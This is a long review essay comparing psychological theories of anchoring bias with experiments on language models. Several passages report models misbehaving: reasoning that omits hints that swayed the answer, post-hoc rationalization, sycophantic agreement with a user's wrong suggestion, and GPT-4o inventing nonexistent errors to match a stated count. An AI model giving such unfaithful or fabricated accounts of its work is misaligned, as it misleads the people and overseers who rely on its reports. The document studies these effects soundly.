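Four steps are best, and they cover 59% of the distance. If the penalty per step were only 0.1 points, nine steps would be best and would cover 87%. A smaller penalty for computation should therefore reduce anchoring, which is the most important prediction for language models.

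Lieder's model differs from the older versions in its stopping rule. Epley and Gilovich's estimator stops when it reaches a plausible value, so it ends at the same edge of the plausible range even if the anchor is more distant. Lieder's estimator sets the number of steps beforehand according to the stakes, so a more distant anchor leaves a proportionally larger error.

In *Empirical evidence for resource-rational anchoring and adjustment*, Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues (2018) tested the effect of penalties for time and error. Participants saw a bus timetable and ten past departure times, then predicted when a passenger's bus would leave. In some rounds they lost points for every second they took, in some for every minute of error, and in some for both. The first experiment supplied no anchor. In the second, participants first answered a comparison question whose anchor was three minutes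 after the scheduled departure of either the first or the second bus. The figures below are the researchers' estimates of the percentage of the distance to the true value that participants covered.

| What cost points | No anchor supplied | Anchor supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 43.6% | 30.0% |
| Errors | 57.8% | 44.4% |
| Time | 19.6% | 24.5% |
| Both | 42.5% | 32.0% |

People adjusted their estimates more when errors were penalized and less when taking time was penalized, whether or not they were given an anchor. This result supports Simmons and colleagues over Epley and Gilovich.

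The percentages are harder to interpret. The researchers inferred adjustment from how closely predictions tracked the actual departure times. But a computer drew those times at random from a distribution, so even the best possible predictions would have tracked them imperfectly. That randomness accounts for part of the apparent shortfall. It can't explain why the stakes mattered, though careless answers under time pressure might. The inferred starting points in the second experiment are also odd. They were only three minutes apart, at 9.74 minutes with the low anchor and 12.69 with the high one, although the two buses in the sample timetable, and so the two anchors, were 20 minutes apart. If people adjusted, most of them probably didn't start from the supplied number.

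### What adjustment could be in a language model

A language model could adjust in two places: across the layers of a single pass, or across the sentences of its written reasoning.

If the adjustment happens across layers, the vector at the final position would first represent a number close to the anchor, and later layers would move it towards the estimate the model gives without one. Researchers can look for this by converting the vector after each layer into provisional scores for the next token, as if the network ended there. For a model that estimates 1,500 fjords without an anchor and 1,900 with an anchor of 2,500, the provisional answers should start near 2,500, pass through values such as 2,200, and end at 1,900.

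Adjustment would show up as provisional answers between 2,500 and 1,500. If the probability of 2,500 fell while that of 1,500 rose, without intermediate values, the two candidates would be competing and the model would not be adjusting one into the other. The test also needs a run without the anchor, since provisional answers change from layer to layer anyway. Long numbers are difficult to test this way because the scores at one position cover only the first token of the answer.

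A single pass also can't stop when it reaches a plausible value. Qwen2.5-7B uses all 28 of its layers for every token, however hard the question is. This is closer to Lieder's preset number of steps, except that the model's designers set the number and the stakes of a question can't change it. On this view, adding layers should reduce anchoring, and larger models in a family do anchor less on SynAnchors. But larger models also know more, which would reduce anchoring on any account.

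One of Huang and colleagues' attempts to reduce anchoring provides indirect evidence on this. They used DoLa, a method that compares the final layer's predictions with those of an earlier layer and favours tokens whose probability has grown in between. If later layers move the answer away from the anchor, exaggerating their contribution should move it further. On comparison questions, the mean index fell from 0.394 to 0.369 or 0.377 for Llama-3.1-8B, depending on which earlier layers they used, and from 0.463 to 0.420 or 0.393 for Qwen2.5-7B. But with incidental anchors, the average change in the answer increased in both models. The reductions are small, and they would also be expected if early layers copied the anchor and later ones diluted it. Huang and colleagues' finding that the anchor's internal states matter mainly in the first half of the network is also consistent with both explanations.

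Adjustment would be easier to recognise in written reasoning. A model might write that 2,500 fjords seems too many, then that 2,000 is still too high, and finally answer 1,800. The number of written steps isn't fixed, so the model could follow either stopping rule. If anchoring arises this way, interrupting the model early should produce answers closer to the anchor, and letting it continue should gradually move them away.

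*Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) provides a suitable method. It cuts a model's reasoning off at fixed percentages of its length, feeds each partial version back to the model and measures the probabilities of the possible answers. On multiple-choice science and general-knowledge questions, the Qwen3 and gpt-oss models became more accurate and more committed to an answer as they received more of the reasoning, mainly because of its content rather than its length. *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) takes similar measurements after every sentence while a reasoning model gives in to a user's wrong suggestion. Its "anchors" are sentences in the reasoning whose removal changes accuracy by at least 50 percentage points, not numbers in the prompt.

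The same cuts on an estimation question would produce a series of estimates. If the model adjusts from the anchor, the estimates should start near it and move away gradually. A sudden jump when the model recalls a relevant fact would be evidence against the adjustment account.

*Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026) gives models the wheel-of-fortune question with 10 as the random number and tells them to reach their estimate "by moving upward or downward from this number". This prompt asks for adjustment, so it does not test whether models adjust on their own. Comparing the results with those from the ordinary wording could still be useful, because the added instruction should change little if models already adjust from the anchor.

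### Whether more computation means less anchoring

The evidence for adjustment in models comes mostly from reasoning models, which do far more computation before answering. They had the lowest overall anchoring rates on SynAnchors. Huang and colleagues compare this with a popular theory in which slower, deliberate thought corrects a fast, automatic judgement. Their advantage was less consistent when the anchors were incidental. Qwen3-235B again had the lowest rate, but DeepSeek-R1 did no better than GPT-4o.

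Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, come closer to isolating reasoning. They had models haggle over the prices of second-hand goods, and sometimes told the seller to open with a price above its target. The buyer scored 1 if it paid its own target price and 0 if it paid the most it should accept. The table gives the drop in the buyer's score when the seller opened high.

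| Buyer | Drop, buyer not warned | Drop, buyer warned |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| o1 (reasoning) | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| QwQ-32B (reasoning) | 0.26 | 0.00 |

The two Qwen models make the more informative comparison, because Alibaba built QwQ from Qwen2.5. QwQ lost significantly less than Qwen2.5, with or without a warning. OpenAI's o1 did no better than GPT-4o until the prompt included a warning that the seller was using the tactic. This resembles Simmons and colleagues' finding, since the warning lets the buyer work out which way to correct, and extra thought can then help. But QwQ didn't need the warning, so the parallel is suggestive at best.

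Even the QwQ result doesn't show movement away from the anchor, because the buyer in a negotiation already has another number to work from, its own target price. Takenami and colleagues describe the sale of an apartment in which the buyer's target was $1,530 and the seller opened at $2,850. GPT-4o settled at $2,400. With o1 as the buyer, the price was $1,950, after what they describe as persistent negotiation towards its target. That looks more like resistance to moving up from $1,530 than adjustment down from $2,850. They say that their study does not address the underlying mechanism.

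Other results, including the five-question test in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, don't show the expected benefit. In *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models*, Lou and Sun (2024) also found that asking GPT-4 and GPT-4o to reason step by step did not help much. The cleanest test would vary the amount of reasoning within one model. Jhang's test of Gemini 3.8 Flash at two reasoning settings would have done this, but it was withdrawn.

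Even if a clean test found that anchoring fell steadily as reasoning grew longer, adjustment might not be the cause, because reasoning may instead produce an independent estimate. A model asked about avocados could ignore the anchor and multiply a harvest of 8 million tonnes by 850 litres of water per kilogram to get 6.8 billion cubic metres (both inputs are invented). If it did this in half of its runs and gave anchored answers with an index of 0.4 in the other half, its mean answers would have an index of about 0.2. With more room to reason, it would do the calculation more often and the index would fall further, as adjustment also predicts.

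The distribution of answers would distinguish adjustment from independent estimation. Adjustment would shift the anchored answers, whereas independent estimates would leave them in place and add a growing cluster around 6.8.

### What the written reasoning reveals

Huang and colleagues also examined what DeepSeek-R1 wrote before answering, using DeepSeek-R1 itself to classify each piece of reasoning. Reasoning was "anchor-constrained" if it relied on the anchor to reach the answer, and "anchor-independent" if it used other knowledge and mentioned the anchor only as a check, or not at all. Questions that showed no anchoring had a smaller share of anchor-constrained reasoning than questions that did. Huang and colleagues infer that other information gradually dilutes the anchor's influence.

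The classes are too broad to test adjustment. The judge's instructions list adjusting up or down from the anchor as a sign of constrained reasoning, but they also list adopting an example value from the prompt and making sure that the answer agrees with the earlier "Higher" or "Lower", which is only consistency. For incidental anchors, a long discussion of whether the number might be relevant is enough to count as constrained reasoning. The correlation could also come from question difficulty. When DeepSeek-R1 can work out an answer, it needs the anchor less and its answer moves less, so both measures fall together even if neither affects the other. A more useful test would be to list all the candidate values in the order the model wrote them and check whether they start at the anchor and move away from it.

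Even that count would depend on models writing down what influences them, which they often don't do. In an experiment described in *Reasoning for No Reason*, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 multiple-choice questions with hints pointing to wrong answers, such as the supposed view of a Stanford professor. The hints swayed both models, but the models frequently didn't mention them in their reasoning. Both models are well over a year old, and a hint that names an answer differs from an irrelevant number. Still, DeepSeek-R1 is the model whose reasoning Huang and colleagues classified, so the anchor may have influenced some of its "anchor-independent" reasoning.

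A model's written reasoning can also show an adjustment that did not produce its answer. According to *Measuring and Mitigating Post-hoc Rationalization* (2026), models that can see an answer while they write their reasoning tend to argue backwards from it, and this reasoning does not necessarily look any worse. A model that had already settled on 1,900 could write a convincing series of steps down from 2,500.

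The written steps can affect the answer even if they are an incomplete account of where it came from. In *From Reasoning to Answer*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues studied three smaller models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. They found that including the reasoning improved the answers, and that attention from the answer's tokens went substantially to the reasoning. Cutting the reasoning short and measuring what the model would answer at each point partly avoids the problem of incomplete accounts, since it doesn't rely on the model's description of how it reached the answer.

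## The selective accessibility account

The adjustment account has trouble with anchors that are already believable. In a 1987 experiment by Northcraft and Neale, people estimated the price of a house listed at $74,900 after seeing one of four figures between $65,900 and $83,900. All four were reasonable prices, so anyone starting from one of them had no way of knowing how far to adjust. The estimates still followed the anchors. Strack and Mussweiler (1997), in *Explaining the Enigmatic Anchoring Effect*, argued that cases like this need a different explanation, and proposed one with three steps:

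1. The comparison question leads a person to test whether the anchor could be the true value.
2. To run the test, the person looks for knowledge that would fit that value, and mostly finds some.
3. That knowledge is still easy to recall when the person has to give an estimate, so the estimate draws on it.

For example, someone asked whether the Mississippi is longer or shorter than 3,000 miles may picture the whole north–south extent of the United States. With an anchor of 200 miles, they need only picture Louisiana. They later base their estimate on that picture, so forgetting the number entirely would not weaken the effect.

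The account applies mainly when a person does not know the answer and the anchor is plausible. A person who knows the Mississippi's length can compare it with any anchor directly, so the anchor should have no influence. Strack and Mussweiler noted that nobody had tested this. Something close to a test has since been run on the language model gpt-oss-120b, and anchors typically left its answers to general-knowledge questions unchanged. When the anchor is absurd, such as 25,000 miles, anyone can tell from general knowledge of rivers that the Mississippi is shorter, so the comparison retrieves little about the Mississippi itself. Strack and Mussweiler explained the effect of such anchors as adjustment to the nearest plausible value.

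### Comparing the height, then estimating the width

Strack and Mussweiler's first experiment, with 32 students, tried to separate the effect of the number itself from the effect of the knowledge it brings to mind. In one version, students said whether the Brandenburg Gate is taller or shorter than either 150 or 25 metres. Half then estimated its height and half its width. Other versions began with the width, or used Cologne Cathedral with anchors of 320 and 60 metres. The researchers took the anchors from the 15th and 85th percentiles of another group's estimates, but told the students they were randomly selected.

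The table gives the average estimates in standard deviations above or below the mean for each question.

| Anchor | Estimate on the same dimension | Estimate on the other dimension |
|---|---|---|
| High | 1.20 | −0.20 |
| Low | −0.55 | −0.44 |
| Difference | 1.75 | 0.24 |

Changing the dimension removed most of the effect. If the number 150 had simply served as a possible answer, it should have shifted estimates of the width as much as estimates of the height, since both are in metres. But knowledge that makes the gate seem tall is not much use for judging how wide it is.

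Each cell of the table represents only eight people, although the difference between the two columns was statistically reliable (p < 0.005). The more serious limitation is that other accounts can also explain the result. A question about whether the gate is taller than 150 metres might be a hint about its height, and it would be a much poorer hint about its width. So the experiment is evidence against an effect of the bare number, but it can't show whether the question shifted people's answers by bringing knowledge to mind or by giving them a hint.

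There is also contrary evidence. *Anchoring, Activation, and the Construction of Values* (Chapman and Johnson, 1999) notes that Wilson and colleagues found an effect across completely different quantities in 1996. After people compared a number with the count of physicians in the phone book, that number influenced their estimates of how many countries belong to the United Nations.

A second experiment by Strack and Mussweiler, again with 32 students, changed the object instead of the dimension. Students compared the mean winter temperature in the Antarctic with −20°C or −50°C, then estimated it for either the Antarctic or Hawaii. A similar pair of questions concerned the birth years of Aristotle and Kant. The high anchor raised estimates by 0.44 standard deviations when the object stayed the same, but lowered them by 0.68 when it changed. Strack and Mussweiler attribute this reversal to people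 using what they know about the Antarctic as a contrast when they judge somewhere as different as Hawaii. If an anchor worked only by coming to mind as a possible answer, it would pull estimates towards it in both cases, so the reversal is harder for rival accounts to explain than the result for the Brandenburg Gate.

The third experiment measured response times. If a plausible anchor makes people retrieve relevant knowledge, they should take longer over the comparison than they would with an implausible anchor, and then estimate more quickly. The 67 people analysed took about 7.2 seconds over comparisons with plausible anchors and 6.5 seconds over implausible ones. Their estimates then took about 4.4 seconds after plausible anchors and 6.6 after implausible ones. These times are converted from the published averages, assuming those are natural logarithms of milliseconds. Implausible anchors,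 such as a length of 45,000 kilometres for the river Elbe, shifted the estimates at least as much as plausible ones did. The response times support the idea that people retrieve relevant knowledge when given a plausible anchor, but anchoring evidently doesn't depend on that retrieval.

### What comes to mind after a comparison

Later experiments looked for the retrieved knowledge itself. Mussweiler and Strack's *Hypothesis-Consistent Testing and Semantic Priming in the Anchoring Paradigm* (1999) reports four studies. In one, which Chapman and Johnson describe, people answered a comparison question, for instance about the length of the Elbe, and listed the features of the river that came to mind. People given a high anchor tended to list thoughts implying a long river, and those given a low anchor thoughts implying a short one. In another study by the same pair, people first compared Germany's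 mean annual temperature with 5°C or 20°C and then recognised words as quickly as they could. The low anchor sped up recognition of words such as "cold" and "snow", and the high anchor sped up recognition of words such as "hot" and "sun".

Chapman and Johnson argue that an anchor makes people think more about the features it shares with the thing they are judging and less about the features that differ. Someone asked to value a bus trip might imagine hard plastic seats and diesel fumes after seeing a low price, but a luxury coach with a bar after seeing a high one. Unusually, this version implies that people with more features in mind should anchor more, because there are more features to select from. In one of Chapman and Johnson's experiments, listing features of the target beforehand did strengthen anchoring.

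They also point to a neglected result from Jacowitz and Kahneman's study. The anchors were chosen so that, among people who saw no anchor, 15% gave an estimate above the high anchor and 15% gave one below the low anchor. Among those who answered the comparison questions, a much larger share said that the true value lay beyond the anchor, so their judgement had already shifted before they were asked for an estimate. This is hard to explain by adjustment, because they had no estimate to adjust yet, but it fits any account in which the anchor changes what people believe.

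Bahník and Strack (2016), in *Overlap of accessible information undermines the anchoring effect*, derived the more surprising prediction that a comparison should make no difference if it retrieves only knowledge that the second question would have retrieved anyway. They asked people to compare New York City's average annual temperature with 102°F or −4°F and then to estimate its average temperature in summer or winter. A high anchor for the whole year should bring warm days to mind, but a question about summer already does that, so the anchor should not change the summer estimate.

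| Anchor for the annual temperature | Winter estimate, °F | Summer estimate, °F |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.5 | 82.7 |
| 102°F | 35.1 | 81.5 |
| −4°F | 30.4 | 78.4 |

The high anchor raised only the winter estimates, and the low anchor lowered only the summer ones. If people had adjusted from the anchor, the high anchor should have raised the estimates for both seasons and the low anchor should have lowered both. Bahník and Strack found a similar pattern with cars. Comparing the price of the average new car with $100,000 raised price estimates for a small city car from $17,157 to $21,354, but comparing it with $1,000 had no reliable effect.

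A simpler explanation is that the ineffective anchor was too close to the usual answer, since it was always the closer of the two. In a further experiment, Bahník and Strack kept the anchor at 102°F but asked about the summer temperature in both questions. Estimates rose to 85.5°F, compared with 82.2°F without an anchor, so 102°F was far enough from the usual answer to have an effect. But this experiment also shows how flexible the selective accessibility account is. To explain the result, one has to assume that comparing the summer temperature with 102°F brings heatwaves to mind, while comparing the annual temperature with 102°F brings to mind only ordinary summer days. That is plausible, but the estimates are the only evidence for it.

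### Failed replications

The middle step of the account has the weakest support. Harris, Blower and colleagues (2019), in *Failures to replicate a key result of the selective accessibility theory of anchoring*, ran four experiments using an existing test that should reveal selective accessibility if it is operating. None produced the expected result, and neither did a fifth experiment with a different method. The researchers were trying to replicate a finding from Mussweiler and Strack's *The use of category and exemplar knowledge in the solution of anchoring tasks* (2000) that people recognised words related to luxury cars faster after comparing the price of an average car with a high anchor. They did not try to replicate the earlier Brandenburg Gate experiment.

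Bahník then tested retrieval more directly in *Anchoring does not activate examples associated with the anchor value* (2021). After a comparison question, people named an example from the category in question. Those who named an example with a higher value also gave higher estimates, so people apparently do base estimates on what comes to mind. However, the anchor did not shift the values of the examples towards it.

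Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025), in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, cite these two papers and write that the selective accessibility model "has been falsified". That seems too strong. Harris and colleagues concluded that some earlier tests had a shaky theoretical basis and advised against using them, and a failed prediction can't refute a theory it doesn't clearly follow from. Bahník's result is stronger evidence against the model, although examples of a category are only one kind of knowledge that a comparison might bring to mind. Röseler and colleagues also tested the main rival, insufficient adjustment, which predicts that limiting people's time strengthens anchoring. They found no sign of this in four preregistered studies with 898 people, but in the first study, people with a time limit didn't report feeling more hurried than people without one.

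### Eye movements

In *Both Insufficient Adjustment and Selective Accessibility Exist in the Anchoring Effect*, Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tracked people's eyes while they made estimates, because final estimates reveal little about the process that produced them. They reasoned that adjustment takes effort, which should widen the pupils and reduce blinking, and that selective accessibility should make people's search of the material on the screen quicker and more directed.

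In the first experiment, 97 students answered general-knowledge questions, estimated the prices of products shown with customer reviews, and estimated quantities in pictures. In the price task, students given an anchor moved their eyes more often than those without one (8.80 versus 7.50 on the study's frequency measure) and spent less time looking at the relevant areas. The picture task gave similar results. Signs of effort were mixed. Students given an anchor blinked less in the price task, but their pupils were only marginally wider (p = 0.086). In the other two tasks they tended, if anything, to blink more.

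Yu and colleagues conclude that both processes are involved, but the eye movements are weak evidence for selective accessibility. On this account, people attend to information that fits the anchor, and a faster search doesn't show what they were looking for. Chapman and Johnson predict more specifically that people will look longer at features resembling the anchor. Testing this in the price task would mean checking whether people given a high anchor looked longer at the favourable reviews. The people with an anchor had also just answered a comparison question about the same product or picture, which could speed up their search whatever number the question contained.

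The second experiment gave 31 students anchors at three distances from the typical answer. When the anchor was more distant, students gave estimates further from it, responded more slowly, had wider pupils and were less confident. The larger gap between anchor and estimate would occur on almost any account. In the avocado example, giving the anchor 40% of the weight turns an anchor of 8.85 into an estimate of 7.59 and an anchor of 10.85 into one of 8.39, so the gap grows from 1.26 to 2.46 without any adjustment process. The slower responses fit adjustment, but Strack and Mussweiler had also found slower estimates after implausible anchors and attributed them to a lack of retrieved knowledge. The wider pupils are probably the best evidence for adjustment here, since they suggest extra effort and not just extra time.

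### What accessible knowledge could be in a model

In a language model, knowledge could become accessible inside the network or in text that the model has written.

Once the model has computed a token's vector, later positions can use the information in it. If the model retrieved something about Norway's deeply indented coast while answering the comparison question about fjords, that information would still be available when it estimated their number. This is a reasonable counterpart of the third step of the account.

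Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so an anchor could influence retrieval only from its own position onwards. In the SynAnchors comparison questions, "fjords" comes before 2500, so the anchor can't affect what the model retrieves at that word. It could affect retrieval later, most plausibly when the second message repeats the question. In the slot-machine prompts, the number comes first and could affect the vectors for "pelican" straight away. The network's structure therefore gives an incidental anchor plenty of opportunity to influence retrieval.

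Context can steer what a model recalls. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (2026) studied questions whose answer depends on a stated condition such as a date. Interventions inside four models showed that the date selects one of several competing facts through two parallel routes whose contributions add up. *Do large language models resemble humans in language use?* (2023) tested word meanings. After reading a sentence in which "post" meant a job, ChatGPT and the open model Vicuna were more likely to associate the word with work. The selective accessibility account needs context to have effects like these, but neither study shows that an irrelevant number selects facts that fit it, because the date was a relevant cue to the right fact and the sentence about a job was a cue to meaning.

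The more familiar way for a comparison to make knowledge accessible is through the text a model writes. After the comparison, a reasoning model might write that Norway has a very long coastline, and later sentences can build on that. A model that replies only "Lower" writes no such facts, so for most SynAnchors models any accessible knowledge would have to be internal.

Response times don't carry over to a single pass, which is equally long for every anchor. Three other predictions do carry over.

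### Whether the comparison question matters

On this account, the comparison starts the process, so removing it should remove most of the effect. A clean test would use four prompts about the same quantity, each containing a high or a low number, with or without an instruction to compare it with the answer. No published experiment on language models seems to have done this.

The lower rates for incidental anchors on SynAnchors are weak evidence for the selective accessibility account, because the incidental and comparison sets differ in too many other ways. They contain different questions, use different measures, and have anchors that are not comparable in size. Huang and colleagues kept the anchors in comparison questions between half and twice the true value. Their incidental anchors include 514 phone notifications, mentioned before a question about how far the Eiffel Tower shrinks in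 winter (15 centimetres). A model could easily respond less to a number 34 times the true value, whether or not it had to make a comparison.

Other studies don't isolate the comparison either. In *Anchors in the Machine*, the number appears in both the description of the scene and the comparison. Jhang included a comparison question in every prompt that had an anchor, but the small index for gpt-oss-120b in that experiment shows that a comparison isn't sufficient to produce anchoring, at least on questions a model can already answer.

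*Cognitive Effects in Large Language Models* (2023) tested OpenAI's GPT-3 without asking for any comparison. The prompt was a fragment of code that set a variable to an arbitrary number, either between 10 and 29 or between 71 and 90, and on the next line asked for the length of a string of 40 to 60 characters. Across 840 queries, the arbitrary number had no apparent effect on the answers. This is what the account predicts, but the study had no matching condition with a comparison, and a model can estimate the length of a string from the string itself.

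Jacowitz and Kahneman's observation suggests another test that would take very little effort. Suppose a model estimates more than 2,500 fjords in 15% of runs without an anchor, but answers "Higher" to the comparison question in 40% of runs. The anchor would then have changed the model's judgement by the first reply. The test would also need the reversed wording ("lower or higher"), in case the model favours one of the words.

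Even if the comparison had a strong effect, that wouldn't favor selective accessibility over the evidence account. The evidence account predicts the same effect, because a number that someone asks about looks more like a hint than a number on a slot machine does.

### Changing the dimension

The Brandenburg Gate experiment would be easy to repeat with a language model, but no one appears to have published a version that asks the model to compare one dimension of an object with a number and then estimate another dimension. The gate would be a poor choice because a current model has probably learned its height. A better choice would be an object that the model has some information about, but not its measurements, such as a provincial town hall.

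The closest evidence comes from *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models*, in which Lou and Sun tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The models showed no consistent anchoring when the hint in a prompt was unrelated to the question, and Lou and Sun suspect that random variation in the answers hid any effect. This broadly agrees with the prediction, since irrelevant information had little effect. But a hint about another subject changes much more than the dimension, and noisy answers are weak evidence that an effect is absent.

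A dimension test would at least count against the simplest form of copying. A model that only repeated an earlier number should be as likely to give 150 metres for the width as for the height. But an attention head that selected numbers by the words attached to them would find the number next to "taller" more readily when the question asked for a height than when it asked for a width. Chapman and Johnson describe a similar proposal about people, made by Kahneman and Knetsch in 1993, that people retrieve an earlier number when it shares surface features with the question. Toronto residents said whether they would pay $25 or $200 to clean up certain lakes. The amount influenced their estimates of what the average resident would give, but not their estimates of the percentage who would give $100.

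The Antarctic and Hawaii questions would make a better test. If considering a high temperature for the Antarctic lowered a model's estimate for Hawaii, neither form of copying could explain the drop.

### Whether the reasons lean towards the anchor

If the account is right, the facts a model produces after a high anchor should support a higher answer than those it produces after a low one. Huang and colleagues classified DeepSeek-R1's reasoning by whether it relies on the anchor, but not by whether the other facts support a higher or lower answer, so their classification doesn't test this prediction. No experiment seems to have tested it with irrelevant numbers.

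Yang (2026), in *Prompt Framing Distorts Count-Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection*, comes closest. Yang gave six models 123 short passages with three to seven language errors each. One version of the prompt overstated the number of errors by exactly two and the other understated it by two, so the stated counts differed by four. Between the two versions, the counts reported by the four GPT and Claude models differed by 3.28 to 3.74, and those reported by the two Gemini models differed by 0.21 or less.

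The models had to list the errors before giving the total, so the lists show how they reached it. One passage had four errors, and GPT-4o found one of them when the prompt gave no number. When Yang told it there were six, it listed the same error and made up five more, including four nonexistent spaces before punctuation marks.

This resembles selective accessibility, but the resemblance may be superficial. Yang stated the number as a fact and told the model to find that many errors, so inventing some was a way of complying. Without a number, GPT-5.4 reported seven errors too many on average. When given the inflated count, it repeated that count exactly for every passage. Knowledge biased towards the anchor would be unlikely to produce such uniform answers. Yang says the experiment can't distinguish anchoring from imitation or from following instructions.

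*Sycophantic Anchors* offers a looser parallel. Simple classifiers applied to a model's internal states identified the sentences that commit it to a user's wrong suggestion, with a balanced accuracy of 74 to 85%. Again, the model had an explicit suggestion to agree with, which an irrelevant number doesn't provide.

Bahník's experiment suggests a more direct test. After a comparison question, a model could list five facts about fjords without using any numbers, and a judge who hadn't seen the anchor could rate whether the facts imply many fjords or few. The experimenter could then give the list to a fresh copy of the model. If the list alone moved the second model's estimate, the facts would account for at least part of the effect. If the lists didn't differ between high and low anchors, that would be strong evidence against selective accessibility in written text, though the internal version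 could still be true.

Huang and colleagues ran a test similar to one suggested by Chapman and Johnson's finding about listing features. As a possible remedy for anchoring, they added a relevant piece of background knowledge to each prompt. With incidental anchors, the share of anchored questions rose from 29% to 62% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 35% to 43% for Qwen2.5-7B. On comparison questions, it rose by five percentage points for Llama and fell by five for Qwen. The increases might have occurred because the prompt contained more information that the anchor could make selectively accessible. But their example of background knowledge, for a question about plastic waste, is that Britain has 27.8 million households. That number could itself act as an anchor, and a measure that ignores direction would count any shift it caused.

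### The slot machine

Huang and colleagues suggest that selective accessibility "may offer a partial analogy" for anchoring in models. They mean the automatic activation of related meanings, and they cite the influence of the words "higher" and "lower" inside the network as a shallow form of it. The analogy is reasonable for questions that contain those words, but it is hard to apply to the incidental anchors they also tested. The account begins with considering whether the anchor could be the answer, and nothing in "The slot machine stopped on 114" prompts a reader to consider whether a pelican weighs 114 kilograms. The two smallest models still met the criterion for anchoring on most such questions.

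This objection depends on an effect that is close to the chance level in the largest models and may be inflated in the small ones by a measure that ignores the direction of the shift. Where the effect is real, a defender of the account has two replies.

One option is to limit the account to comparison questions. Strack and Mussweiler did so in 1997, when they suggested in a footnote that the anchoring Wilson and colleagues found after people copied out pages of numbers might have a different cause. A second mechanism would then have to explain the effect of incidental anchors on models. This is possible, but a mechanism that can move an answer without a comparison presumably also operates when there is one, so it is unclear how much is left for selective accessibility to explain.

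The other reply is to drop the hypothesis from the account. Perhaps reading 114 activates a general idea of largeness, which makes facts about large pelicans easier to retrieve. A model's rough representation of magnitude could conceivably work this way. But a general idea of largeness should affect an estimate of width as much as one of height, so this version no longer predicts the Brandenburg Gate result, which was the original reason for explaining the effect by knowledge rather than by numbers.

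Invented quantities are a problem for both versions. When gpt-oss-120b estimated quantities it could not have learned about, its answers moved almost exactly as far as the anchors did. The model may have had general knowledge about quantities of that type, but it had no facts about the particular quantity, so it had none that could fit a high anchor better than a low one. Selective accessibility requires relevant knowledge to select from, but the effect was largest when the model had almost none.

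## The view that the model treats the number as evidence

If the model treats an anchor as evidence, the anchor should influence its answer most when the question is about an invented quantity, because the model then has no other evidence.

Training text would encourage a model to treat the number as evidence, because writers seldom put a number just before a question for no reason. In a maths problem the numbers are the data, and someone who asks whether Norway has more than 2,500 fjords has probably looked up the answer. A model that ignored such numbers would be worse at predicting how texts continue. Few texts put an unrelated number before a question, as when a mention of a slot machine precedes a question about pelicans, so training gives a model little practice at ignoring a number like 114.

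Under this argument, the model might weight each number by how informative it is. Or it might give any nearby number roughly the weight that worked best on average in training, even if the prompt describes the number as random. The second possibility is harder to test because it is compatible with most failures to discount an anchor.

### The conversational explanation of anchoring in people

Schwarz (1993), in *Judgement in a Social Context*, makes a similar argument about people. It starts from the philosopher Paul Grice's idea that people in conversation expect each other to be, among other things, truthful, clear and relevant. Listeners therefore assume that whatever a speaker tells them is relevant. Psychologists violate this expectation when they give participants useless information, but the participants have no reason to suspect it. Schwarz argues that this misunderstanding partly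 explains many apparent errors of judgement.

Schwarz and colleagues tested the idea in 1991 with a well-known problem. Participants read a description of a man who enjoyed carpentry, sailing and mathematical puzzles. He came from a group in which 30% were engineers and the rest were lawyers. Participants who believed that a psychologist had written the description put the probability that he was an engineer at 76%. Those who believed that a computer had assembled the same description from randomly chosen sentences put it at 40%.

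Zhang and Schwarz (2013), in *The power of precise numbers*, applied the explanation to numbers. A precise figure such as $29.75 influenced people's later estimates more than a round one such as $30 when it came from a person, but not when an automated procedure supplied it. This makes sense if people assume that someone who says $29.75 has a reason for being so exact. Janiszewski and Uy (2008), in *Precision of the anchor influences the amount of adjustment*, had instead attributed the stronger effect of precise anchors to smaller adjustments. They proposed that people adjust away from a precise number in finer steps, so the same number of steps moves their estimates less. But that doesn't explain why the source of the number should matter.

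The conversational explanation also applies to questions that have no real answer. Schwarz describes a survey that asked German students for their opinion of an "educational contribution", which the researchers had made up. Students viewed it more favourably when the previous question was about money the Swedish government pays students than when it was about American tuition fees. They used the context to work out what the question meant. A model asked about an invented quantity may adopt the only available figure for much the same reason.

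Conversation can't explain all human anchoring, and Schwarz doesn't claim that it explains every bias. Wilson, Houston and colleagues (1996) found in *A New Look at Anchoring Effects* that uninformative numbers can influence people who were never asked to compare them with anything. Mussweiler, Englich and Strack, in *Anchoring effect*, report an experiment with judges in which a computer science student played the prosecutor. Judges who considered a demand for 34 months in prison gave sentences almost 8 months longer than those who considered a demand for 12 months. The anchoring index was about 0.36, the same as in the wheel experiment, even though the demand had no legal expertise behind it.

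### Weighting a hint by its precision

The evidence account has an exact form. If a prior estimate and a hint have independent, normally distributed errors, the best way to combine them is to weight each by its precision, which is 1 divided by its variance:

estimate = (prior mean ÷ σₚ² + anchor ÷ σₐ²) ÷ (1 ÷ σₚ² + 1 ÷ σₐ²)

Here σₚ is the standard deviation of the prior estimate, and σₐ is the standard deviation of the hint's error. The anchor's share of the total weight is

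w = σₚ² ÷ (σₚ² + σₐ²)

Suppose the prior mean is 70 and the anchor is 100, with a standard deviation of 20 for the anchor. If the prior's standard deviation is 5, the precisions are 0.04 for the prior and 0.0025 for the anchor, so the anchor gets about 6% of the weight and the answer is 71.8. If the prior's standard deviation is 15, the anchor gets 36% of the weight and the answer is 80.8. The anchor's weight, w, equals the anchoring index as long as the high and low anchors are equally reliable.

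If the model has almost no prior knowledge, σₚ is very large and w approaches 1, which matches gpt-oss-120b's results on invented quantities.

*Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers* (2026) notes that people often come close to this rule when they combine information from different senses. Models can approximate it too. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) gave six models an image and a verbal cue that indicated slightly different values for the same quantity. The weight the models gave the image rose with the weight an ideal observer would have given it. Such tests need to vary the reliability of the cues because, as *Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs* (2025) warns, a pull towards a prior is not enough to show that a model is weighing evidence in this way.

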